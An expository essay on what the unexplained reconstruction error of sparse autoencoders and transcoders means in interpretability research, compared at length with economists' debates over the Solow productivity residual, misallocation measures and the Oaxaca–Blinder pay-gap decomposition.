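# What the unexplained remainder of an interpretability decomposition tells us

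## What a decomposition explains and what it leaves over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers try to break a network's internal activity into parts that a person can understand, and then work out how those parts produce the output. With current methods, the parts typically rebuild most of the activity, by some measure, but never all of it. The unexplained part could be noise that the model never uses, or it could contain the mechanism the researcher hoped to find. What we can conclude from the remainder depends on how the method works and how "most" is measured.

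### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, the model holds a vector x for each token, a list of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. In a mid-sized model, x has a few thousand entries. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these vectors form a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. (The word "residual" here comes from network design and does not refer to anything left over.) Attention layers move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. Each hidden unit of an MLP, called a neuron, computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream.

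Early attempts to understand such networks by labelling neurons one by one ran into trouble because many neurons respond to more than one concept. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this account, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than d concepts, some directions must overlap, and anything that detects one concept also responds slightly to others whose directions overlap with it.

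The overlap does little harm if the concepts are rare, because two neighbours seldom occur together. In the smallest case, two concepts share one dimension, one stored as positive numbers and the other as negative. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU) recovers the positive concept correctly whenever the negative one is absent, and a mirror-image readout recovers the negative concept. As the concepts become rarer, the unexplained share of each falls towards zero. Shi and colleagues contrast this with purely linear readouts, which always leave at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

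Superposition became the main reason for giving up on neurons, but late in 2026 several researchers argued that this was premature. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, agree that most neurons have one dominant role but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

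Neurons have the advantage that a description using all of them has no reconstruction error. But nobody can read all of them for every token, and a remainder comes back as soon as the analyst keeps only the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only a few of these blocks for each token, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in loss. As the models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share they had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so the larger models look simpler by share but much more complicated by count.

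### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the argument about remainders concerns a different tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, and each has a direction and, on any given input, a strength. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, set out the basic form. An encoder turns the activation into strengths:

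h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

Each row of the matrix W_E belongs to one latent and measures how far the activation points that latent's way. The bias b_E acts as a threshold, and the ReLU sets everything below it to zero. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions, which are the columns of W_D, each multiplied by its strength, together with a fixed offset:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small:

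L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term, which pushes most strengths to zero, is the sum of the strengths times a number λ that the researcher picks. The dictionary usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, often many more, so that it can find overlapping concepts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with four latents per dimension and let 64 latents be active on each token. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is strong and describes the latent.

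A decomposition can reconstruct activations well without explaining them. An activation's own coordinates reconstruct it perfectly but explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, at the other extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, and this would also explain nothing about the model. A useful dictionary has to be both sparse and reasonably small, which introduces some reconstruction error.

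Part of the error follows from the loss above. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one latent's direction, which has length 1, and that its true strength is s. Training favours the h that minimises (s − h)² + λh. Setting the derivative to zero gives h = s − λ/2 (for s larger than λ/2), so the SAE underestimates the strength by λ/2 even when its direction is exactly right. Researchers call this shrinkage. Later designs mostly avoid it. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strengths. Both still limit how many latents may be active at once and leave an error.

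### The remainder

That error is the remainder. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, it is

e(x) = x − SAE(x)

where SAE(x) is the reconstruction x̂. It is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and there is one for every token. "Dark matter", the name in that paper's title, has caught on for what SAEs fail to explain.

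Researchers obtain e(x) by subtraction, much as economists obtain productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. No part of the SAE represents the remainder, and nobody has measured it separately, so it contains everything the SAE omits or fits badly. This includes concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned, concepts whose latent failed to activate, errors from shrinkage, any curved or dense structure in the activations that a few straight directions can only approximate, and any noise. Subtraction alone can't distinguish between these.

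The remainder e(x) can also contain errors that the SAE introduced. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) and a latent activates by mistake, so that the reconstruction is (2, 1). The remainder is then (0, −1), which is the SAE's mistake with the sign reversed, even though the activation's second coordinate was zero. A different SAE trained on the same activations would leave a different remainder, so the properties of e(x) always depend on both the model and the SAE.

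Adding the remainder back restores the activation exactly, and many experiments use this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts an SAE into the running model, computes the remainder e on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the model's outputs don't change. This would work with any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because x = SAE(x) + e(x) by definition, so a perfect match is no evidence that the dictionary is good. On the prompts in that study, the unexplained share of variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22, and the outputs matched at both layers.

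### Transcoders and error nodes

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network but not how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that tracing the computation from one SAE to the next is awkward because a typical latent combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The paper's alternative is the transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input and so imitates what the layer computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extends this to a cross-layer version, in which a latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If y is the true output of the MLP at layer ℓ, the prediction ŷ is the sum of what the latents at layers 1 to ℓ contribute to it.

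Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a model whose errors can build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the gap y − ŷ at each layer and token and add it back. They then draw a diagram of the computation. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the recorded gaps, which are called error nodes. Its connections give the size of each node's direct contribution to the next. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the diagram shows what the unexplained part affects but not where it came from. With the error nodes included and the model's attention patterns held fixed, the totals in the diagram match the original model exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare it to a Taylor approximation,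 which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They test their diagrams by perturbing latents and checking whether the model changes as predicted.

### Variance, loss and divergence

The commonest measure of the remainder's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delisle and Tan write it as

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E is the average over a sample of tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. The top line is the average squared length of the remainder. The bottom line is the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would get 1.

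A reconstruction can explain most of the variance and still omit everything a later layer uses. Take the mean as zero, and let the activation be (3, 4, 1) and the reconstruction (3, 3.5, 0). The remainder is (0, 0.5, 1), with squared length 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. The unexplained share is therefore 1.25/26, or 4.8%, and a researcher could fairly report that the dictionary explains 95% of the variance. But if a later layer uses only the third coordinate, the reconstruction has removed all of its input. If the reconstruction were (3, 2.88, 1) instead, the unexplained share would still be 4.8%, but that layer would lose nothing.

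This happens because FVU averages the unexplained share over directions, weighting each direction by its variance. In the example, the third coordinate supplies 1/26 of the total variance, so losing it completely adds less than 4 percentage points to FVU. Weighting the three coordinates' unexplained shares equally (0%, 1.6% and 100%) would give about 34% for the same reconstruction. Published figures also do not all use the same formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator, where Delisle and Tan use its mean square. An SAE whose error was the same nonzero vector on every token would score perfectly by the first formula but not by the second.

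Other measures look at the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered compares three values of it:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H_orig)

H_orig is the loss of the original model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss after deleting the activation, usually by setting it to zero. The fraction measures how much of the increase in loss from deletion the reconstruction avoids.

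Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss after deletion is 13 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3. The SAE then recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%. Even so, the rise in loss from 2 to 3 is severe. It cuts the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token to e⁻¹, or 37%, of what it was. The score is high because deletion raises the loss so much. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, so a loss of 13 is worse than guessing with a vocabulary of that size. The method of deletion also varies between studies. Karvonen and colleagues set the activation to zero, and others set it to its mean, which may do less damage. If the loss after deletion had been 7, the same SAE would have recovered only 80%. A reader therefore needs the three losses as well as the score to tell how badly the reconstruction hurt the model.

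Cross-entropy also ignores how the model spreads probability over the tokens that did not come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two whole distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/Q(t)]

with the sum running over all possible next tokens t. It is zero only if P and Q are the same. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the model with the reconstruction gives them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first token is the one that comes next. The loss on this token is 0.69 in both cases, and the divergence from the original to the altered distribution is 0.30, so it registers a change that the loss misses. Taken in the other direction the divergence is 0.64, and here too papers differ. Both *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) and *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, turn the divergence into a score by dividing by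 its value after deletion and subtracting the result from 1. The former puts the original distribution first and the latter puts it second.

### Shares of different things

Measured sizes of the remainder vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what people divide by. Shi and colleagues warn that the literature uses "dark matter" for several quantities with different denominators, which one cannot treat as estimates of a single unexplained fraction. Four kinds of share are in common use:

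| Share | What goes on top | What goes underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Variance of the activations less the mean squared error | Variance of the activations |
| Loss recovered | Damage that the reconstruction avoids | Damage from deleting the activation |
| Weighted paths | Influence that reaches the output without passing an error node | All influence from input to output in the diagram |
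| Prompts explained | Prompts whose diagram satisfies the researcher | Prompts the researcher tried |

No formula converts one row into another. In the example with three coordinates, explaining 95% of the variance was compatible with either a total loss or no loss for the layer downstream, so the variance figure put no limit on the damage. For weighted paths, a single error node disqualifies the whole path. If a fifth of the influence at each step comes from error nodes, 64% of a two-step chain is clean, but only 51% of a three-step chain. A method can therefore improve its score just by shortening the chains. Cross-layer transcoders shortened them from 3.7 steps to 2.3 on average in a comparison described by Shi and colleagues, who offer this as a possible reason why the path score improved much more than a related score based on single connections. The last row depends on a person's judgment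 of what counts as a satisfying explanation.

Even within a row, the result depends on the sample. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often their replacement model, without error nodes, picked the same next token as the original, and got 50% for their largest transcoder on an 18-layer model. They had kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to filter out what they called "boring" tokens. The figure would presumably have been higher on ordinary text, without anyone understanding the model better.

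Researchers who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what a remainder means. Some regard it mainly as unfinished work that larger and better-trained dictionaries will keep reducing. Others think part of it cannot be expressed as a sparse sum of fixed directions, so scaling up the same kind of dictionary will never remove that part. A third group thinks explained variance is the wrong measure, since a direction's variance may have little to do with how much the model depends on it.

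## How economists argued over the productivity residual

Economists have had a similar disagreement since the 1950s over the part of economic growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. They call it the productivity residual, the Solow residual or total factor productivity growth. In the early studies it was large, and in some it was much larger than the part they could explain. Some economists thought it measured technical progress, while others expected it to almost disappear once statisticians measured capital and labour properly. Later economists found ways to test what was in it, and much the same argument arose over other residuals, including the unexplained part of the pay gap between men and women.

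### Growth accounting

The calculation starts from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = A F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (such as buildings, machines and land) and L is labour. A scales output up or down for any given amounts of K and L. Writing g for a growth rate, the formula implies that over a short period

g_Y = g_A + ε_K g_K + ε_L g_L

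Here ε_K is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and labour stays the same. The corresponding elasticity for labour is ε_L. National statistics supply the growth rates of Y, K and L, but nobody can observe the elasticities directly.

Robert Solow, in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), replaced them with shares of income, which statisticians do observe. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, sets out the steps. In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring capital until the last unit adds only as much to revenue as it costs. If p is the price of output and r is the yearly cost of a unit of capital, this means that p(∂Y/∂K) = r. Multiplying both sides by K/(pY) gives

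ε_K = (∂Y/∂K)(K/Y) = rK/(pY) = s_K

where s_K is the share of total income that goes to capital. The same argument gives ε_L = s_L for labour, so that

residual = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_L g_L

and, if the assumptions hold, the residual equals g_A.

Economists usually also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. The two elasticities then add up to 1, and the payments to capital and labour together equal the value of output. Hulten points out that the substitution above works without this assumption, but economists need it in practice because firms own most of the capital they use, so there is no market rent to observe. Economists usually count all income that does not go to labour as capital's share instead, which means that any monopoly profits are included in it too.

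Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and that capital receives a third of income. Capital contributes 1.33 percentage points of the growth and labour contributes 0.67, which leaves a residual of 1 point. If firms also ran their machines 2% more intensively that year, the services they got from capital grew by about 6% and contributed 2 points, so the residual is only 0.33 points. An economist who counted only the machines would have missed that two thirds of the apparent productivity growth came from working them harder.

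### Technical change or ignorance

Solow applied his method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. He attributed about seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to workers having more capital. He used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the production function, including the effects of a better-educated workforce. Many later readers used the term but forgot how broadly he had defined it.

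A year earlier, Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, had found an equally large residual and drawn a more cautious conclusion. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per person roughly quadrupled, while hours worked per person fell slightly and capital per person about tripled. When he weighted labor and capital by their incomes in the 1920s, total inputs per person rose by only 14%, which implied that productivity had risen by about 250%. Weighting by incomes in the 1870s instead gave 44% for inputs and 175% for productivity, so productivity still accounted for most of the growth.

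Abramovitz wrote that, since economists knew little about what makes productivity rise, the result was "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth" and an indication of where to look next. He thought the true figure was probably smaller, because the usual statistics missed some of the growth in inputs. Fewer teenagers and old men were working, so the average hour of labour had probably become more productive. Statistics on capital left out spending on health, education and research, which also raises future output. And if large economies are more efficient because they are large, part of the productivity growth was a result of having more labour and capital. He still expected a huge part of growth to remain unexplained after these corrections.

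Anyone who believes that the residual measures technical change can use it straight away, for example to compare countries or forecast growth, while someone who believes that it measures ignorance must first find out what is in it. Griliches wrote in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (1994) that the early authors knew large residuals were an embarrassment, but had turned them "from a gap in our understanding into an intellectual asset" by attributing them to technical change.

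The residual is an inaccurate measure of technical progress. Hulten lists several things besides technology that end up in it, such as measurement error, omitted inputs and better organisation. He also notes that the only improvements it captures are those that cost nothing. When a firm pays for research, the researchers' wages and laboratories usually count as labour and capital, so growth accounting subtracts at least part of what the research achieved. An economy could therefore have rapid technical progress and a small residual if its firms paid for most of that progress.

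### Measuring the inputs properly

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, took the position furthest from Solow's. Calling the residual "technical progress", they argued, explains nothing. Their hypothesis was that growth in inputs would account for nearly all growth in output if economists measured both accurately. They started from a conventional estimate for the private US economy between 1945 and 1965, with a residual of 1.60 points a year, and corrected one error at a time:

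| Correction, added to those above it | Residual, points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Combine different goods and inputs using weights that change over time | 1.49 |
| Use better prices for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41 |
| Allow for how intensively firms used capital and labour | 0.96 |
| Weight each type of capital by its yearly cost | 0.58 |
| Weight workers by what people with their schooling earn | 0.10 |

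The correction to prices shows how an error in the data can appear as productivity growth. Official statisticians estimated the price of most new buildings from what builders paid for labour and materials. If builders become more efficient, the price of a finished building rises more slowly than the cost of those inputs. The official index for new construction rose by 50% between 1947 and 1959, while an index based on finished structures rose by only 26%. Dividing spending by a price that rises too fast makes the quantity of new building look too small. This lowers measured output, and also measured capital in every later year. Jorgenson and Griliches showed that when capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, the error in capital outweighs the error in output and productivity growth is overstated. This was the case in the United States throughout the period.

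The correction for types of capital weighted each asset by its yearly cost instead of its purchase price. This gave more importance to short-lived equipment, because a $1,000 machine that lasts five years has to earn much more each year than a $1,000 building that lasts fifty, or nobody would buy it. The correction for labour used the relative earnings of men with different amounts of schooling, so that replacing a worker who had left school early with a graduate counted as an increase in labour. After all the corrections, inputs accounted for 96.7% of the growth in output, up from 52.4% at the start.

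Jorgenson and Griliches thought that people accumulate knowledge much as they accumulate machines, by paying for it and expecting a return, and that the returns were roughly similar to those on other investments. They did not conclude that new knowledge was unimportant.

They admitted that the adjustment for intensity of use was the weakest part of their work. They estimated it from how heavily factories used their electric motors and assumed that all other capital, in and out of manufacturing, followed the same trend. They had no figures for year-to-year changes, so booms and recessions still affected the result. Their final measure of productivity fell by 9% from the peak of 1945 to the trough of 1958, and rose by 11.5% from the trough of 1949 to the peak of 1965. When they started from the peak of 1953 instead of 1945, their corrections reduced the residual from 2.12 points a year to 0.72,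 which is a large reduction but leaves a residual that is hard to call negligible.

### Denison's objections

Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution had estimated a residual of 1.37 points a year from 1950 to 1962. In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), he tried to explain why his figure was so much higher than the 0.10 that Jorgenson and Griliches had found. Part of the answer was the choice of years. Starting in 1945 gave the lowest figure, and the end of the war and of price controls made that year's output hard to compare with later years. On their series, the residual was 0.74 points a year from 1948 to 1965 and 0.30 for Denison's years. They had also defined output differently and left out government, but the effects of these two differences almost exactly cancelled. That left a gap of more than a point to explain.

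The largest cause was the adjustment for how intensively firms used their capital. Hulten describes Denison as arguing that the electricity data implied firms were using their capital more and more intensively, even between comparable points in the business cycle. Once Denison removed this adjustment and compared the same years, the residual was far from zero.

Denison also argued that Jorgenson and Griliches had given capital too much weight. They had valued output at market prices, which include sales taxes and similar taxes, and counted everything that did not go to labour as income from property. This put the taxes into capital's share and raised it from 29.2% to 36.2%. Because capital was growing faster than labour, the larger weight on capital made the residual smaller.

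Their disagreement over how to define output was different because better data could not resolve it. Denison preferred to subtract from output the capital that wears out during production. He argued that people want television sets, and have no more reason to want machine tools to wear out than to want the metal in the sets used up. Jorgenson and Griliches did not make this deduction. Hulten sides with them if the purpose is to measure production, since workers and machines make whole units of output, which nobody adjusts for depreciation when they leave the factory. Denison's definition is suited to measuring how much better off people are, so the two sides were partly measuring different things.

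According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021), Jorgenson and Griliches revised their estimates in a reply to Denison and attributed a much larger part of growth to productivity, although the two sides kept arguing about capital. Griliches later said the consensus in this literature was that measurement errors might matter a good deal but could not explain the residual away.

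Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, credits them with the modern form of growth accounting, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the OECD's productivity manual both use. Their detailed accounts of capital and labour were useful even though the claim that motivated this work was too strong.

### Hall's invariance test

Denison and his opponents argued over each correction on its merits, and an economist who distrusted the data on electric motors could reject that step. Robert Hall took a different approach in two papers published in 1988 and 1990. He reasoned that if the residual measures only changes in technology, it should be unrelated to anything that neither affects technology nor results from it, a property he called invariance. Military spending is the standard example, because a government that orders more tanks and uniforms raises demand but doesn't make factories more efficient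 that year. Hall also used changes in the world oil price and the political party of the president.

The residual failed the test in many American industries. It moved with one or more of these variables, so something other than technology was affecting it. Hall attributed this mainly to market power, together with increasing returns to scale.

Market power can have this effect. Suppose labour receives 60% of a firm's revenue and the firm charges 25% more than its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Extra labour then produces output worth 25% more than the extra wages, so the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, higher than labour's share of 0.6. If a military order leads the firm to employ 3% more labour with the same capital and technology, output rises by 0.75 × 3% = 2.25%. Growth accounting attributes only 0.6 × 3% = 1.8% to labour and counts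 the remaining 0.45% as productivity growth, although productivity has not changed.

A failed test shows that the residual contains something besides technology, but not what it is. If the firm had responded to the order by running its machines for longer, an economist who ignored this would also have found a residual that rose with military spending. The variables used in the test may also affect technology themselves. Military spending pays for research that may eventually improve civilian technology, though probably not within the same year, and a high oil price can lead firms to change how they produce.

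Passing the test would not have proved much either, because the test can detect only errors that move with the variables the economist has chosen. If an error in a price index added half a point to the residual every year, whatever the government spent on defence, the residual would always be wrong but still unrelated to military spending.

### Markups and shifts between industries

Market power affects the residual for a whole economy in another way, even if most industries have little of it. Basu and Fernald (1997), in *Aggregate Productivity and Aggregate Technology*, point out that an hour of labour can add more output in some industries than in others. Suppose that all workers earn $40 an hour. One more hour of work then adds $40 of output in a competitive industry and $50 in an industry that charges 25% above marginal cost. If a worker moves from the first to the second, national output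 rises by $10 an hour with no change in total labour, so the residual rises although no firm has improved its technology.

Such moves probably follow the business cycle. Makers of durable goods such as cars expand more than other firms in a boom, and if they also have higher markups, every boom will raise measured productivity. Basu and Fernald found that materials also affect the measure. Official statistics subtract a firm's materials at their purchase price, but where there is market power, the materials add more than that to the value of output, and the difference is counted as productivity.

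They estimated these effects for 34 industries that together make up the private US economy, then removed the effects from the residual. Their measure of technology was the remainder, which was much less correlated with output than the residual was, and almost uncorrelated with the use of capital and labour.

This was a problem for the popular real business cycle models, which treat the residual as a series of technology shocks that explain booms and slumps. The theory was attractive partly because the residual rises when output and employment rise. But if a boom raises the residual by moving workers into high-markup industries, part of the supposed cause of the boom is really one of its effects. Basu and Fernald did not conclude that technology shocks were unimportant, since a genuine shock could also move workers in this way, which could amplify its effect.

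That study assumed that statisticians measure inputs correctly, so it left out changes in how hard people and machines work. Basu, Fernald and Miles Kimball corrected for these changes in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). They reasoned that a firm that lengthens its working week is probably also working its staff and machines harder, so changes in hours per worker can stand in for unrecorded effort. After this further correction, they found that when technology improved, input use fell at first and output rose only after a delay. The raw residual, by contrast, had suggested that improvements in technology and high employment go together.

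Basu and Fernald also defended the residual. When a worker moves to an industry where the work is worth more, people have more goods to consume or invest. They showed that a slightly modified residual approximates the change in a typical consumer's welfare, even when firms have market power. They refused to call the gap between productivity and technology a "bias" because a residual that measures technology poorly can still measure welfare well.

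### Misallocation

The argument resumed when economists gave a name to productivity differences between firms. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied revenue productivity, which is a firm's revenue divided by a measure of the capital and labour it uses. They interpreted differences between firms in the same industry as evidence of misallocation, meaning that taxes, regulations, poor access to credit or something similar keep capital and labour in the wrong firms.

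The argument for this interpretation is short. Let A be the number of units a firm makes from one unit of inputs, and let c be the cost of that unit of inputs. Making one unit of output costs c/A. If every firm charges the same multiple μ of its cost, its price is P = μc/A, and its revenue per unit of inputs is

P × A = μc

A firm's efficiency, A, drops out of its revenue productivity because a firm that is twice as efficient charges half the price. All firms in the industry should therefore have the same revenue productivity. If one firm's is higher, in this model something must be preventing it from expanding. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that China could raise its manufacturing productivity by 30–50%, and India by 40–60%, if they reduced these differences to the US level.

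Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, showed that the interpretation holds only under the strict assumptions that every firm has the same markup and a constant cost per unit. Otherwise, the supposed distortions may only reflect shifts in demand for a firm's product or costs that vary with how much it makes.

Overhead costs are a simple example. Suppose two plants sell at the same price, and an hour of production work adds $100 of output at either. Each plant also needs 20 office staff, however much it makes. One has few customers and employs 20 production workers, so its 40 employees bring in $2,000 an hour, or $50 each. The other has more customers and employs 80 production workers, so its 100 employees bring in $8,000 an hour, or $80 each. Moving a production worker from one plant to the other would not change the total value of output. But an economist using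 Hsieh and Klenow's formulas would conclude that something was keeping the larger plant from growing.

Haltiwanger and colleagues also had data that separated prices from quantities, so they could test the assumptions directly. The assumptions appeared to fail, particularly those about demand. Much of the variation in revenue productivity reflected shifts in demand, either directly or through distortions correlated with those shifts. They warned that the method might be most likely to find false distortions in firms that are better than their competitors. Capital and labour in China or India may still be misallocated, but the spread of revenue productivity is not enough by itself to determine how much output is lost as a result.

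### Discrimination

Labour economists have a residual of their own, which comes from comparing the average pay of two groups. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published the method in 1973. The economist first runs a separate regression of pay on characteristics such as schooling and experience for men and for women. If w̄ is average pay, x̄ is the average of the characteristics and β is the pay that goes with each of them, then

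w̄_M − w̄_F = (x̄_M − x̄_F)β_M + x̄_F(β_M − β_F)

The first term on the right is the explained part, what the difference in characteristics would be worth at men's rates of pay. The second is the unexplained part, which arises because men and women are paid differently for the same characteristics. The characteristics include a constant, so a difference in starting pay counts as unexplained.

Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $1 for each year of experience, and average 12 years. Women earn $9 an hour plus $0.80 for each year, and average 10 years. Average pay is then $22 for men and $17 for women, a gap of $5. Men's two extra years of experience explain 2 × $1 = $2 of the gap. The other $3 comes from men's higher starting pay, which adds $1, and their higher pay for each year of experience, which adds 10 × $0.20 = $2. Many people would report that discrimination accounts for this $3, or 60%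 of the gap.

The result depends on whose rates the economist uses. If the economist values the difference in experience at women's rates instead, that difference explains only $1.60, and $3.40 is unexplained. Deciding which version is more correct requires some view of what everyone would earn if there were no discrimination.

One objection is that the $3 may be too high, because the regression leaves out other things that affect pay. The survey might not record what people studied, for example, or whether they work nights. If such differences account for $2 an hour, only $1 is due to discrimination in pay.

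The opposite objection is that $3 may be too low, because discrimination can also affect the characteristics that the regression controls for. If employers laid off women first in the last recession, for example, that could account for one of the two missing years of experience. The $1 attributed to that year would then also be due to discrimination, although the regression counts it as explained. Similarly, adding occupation to the regression usually makes the unexplained part smaller, but this justifies a lower estimate of discrimination only if women were free to enter the better-paid occupations.

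A smaller residual is not necessarily a better estimate. Some added variables remove legitimate differences in pay, and others remove part of what the economist was trying to measure. The regression alone doesn't show which is which, since both reduce the unexplained part. An economist can calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to change the conclusion, but deciding which differences are legitimate requires evidence about how people got their jobs and experience.

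### What economists learned

Jorgenson and Griliches wanted to eliminate the productivity residual, but they held that a correction explains part of it only if the correction rests on new evidence, such as data on the relative wages of workers with different schooling. Denison had remarked that productivity growth would disappear if economists counted every rise in what a worker or machine produces as an increase in the quantity of input. Jorgenson and Griliches agreed that this would be worthless, because the residual would then be zero by definition. If an economist adopts a new unit of measurement without new evidence, the resulting change in productivity is "simply definitional".

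Some residuals in official statistics are small because of how output is measured. Syverson (2018), in *What Can Be Done to Measure Productivity Better?*, notes that nobody has a good measure of what schools, hospitals or governments produce, so statisticians often estimate their output from what they spend on staff and equipment. If output is estimated entirely from inputs, the two grow at the same rate and measured productivity never changes, even if schools and hospitals become more efficient. Industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as farming and manufacturing, fell from 37.1% of the US economy in 1947 to 15.7% in 2017.

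Griliches came to think that data were a bigger obstacle than theory. He compared 143 manufacturing industries to see whether those that spent more on research had faster productivity growth. For 1973–89 the coefficient on research was 0.36, but it fell to 0.13 when he left out the computer industry. He traced much of this drop to the price data, rather than to research no longer raising productivity in most other industries. In 1986 official statisticians had introduced a price index for computers that accounted for improvements in quality, but they did not do the same for any other high-technology product. The computer index fell by 15% or more a year.

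This made productivity growth in other advanced industries look too low. It also made the figure for computers too high, because the statistics did not reflect the falling price of the chips used in them and so undercounted the chips. Griliches made rough corrections for computers, electronic components and drugs. These raised the coefficient for 1978–89 from 0.30 to 0.46 with computers included, and from 0.12 to 0.35 without them.

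The label "technical change" had also encouraged people to expect too much. Griliches recalled that economists had hoped the recent rates of technical change would continue. In the official US figures that Hulten reports for private business, the residual averaged 2.1 points a year from 1948 to 1973, about half of all growth, and 0.3 points from 1973 to 1996. Economists had measured the residual for decades but could not predict this fall. They later proposed many explanations, including oil prices and a decline in useful inventions, but Griliches found none of them very convincing.

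Economists can break the residual down further by estimating the production function itself. Hulten describes a study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of the US electrical machinery industry, where the residual grew by 1.99% a year between 1960 and 1980. They attributed 42% of it to economies of scale, 35% to technical innovation and 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs, which left 2% unexplained. But this method requires more assumptions about the form of the production function, and Hulten warns that such estimates can be fragile. He recommends also calculating the simple residual as a benchmark for the more complicated results.

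Economists kept calculating the residual despite these arguments. Hulten defends it as a consistent way of organising data on growth, as long as people do not treat it as a direct measure of technology. Abramovitz had suggested much the same use for it in 1956, as an indication of where to look. Interpretability researchers who shrink their own remainder will likewise have to show that they have explained more of the model, and not just changed what counts as explained.

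## The view that better dictionaries will shrink the remainder

The most optimistic view is that the remainder mostly comes from faults in the SAE and that better SAEs will keep reducing it. Jorgenson and Griliches took a similar position on the productivity residual.

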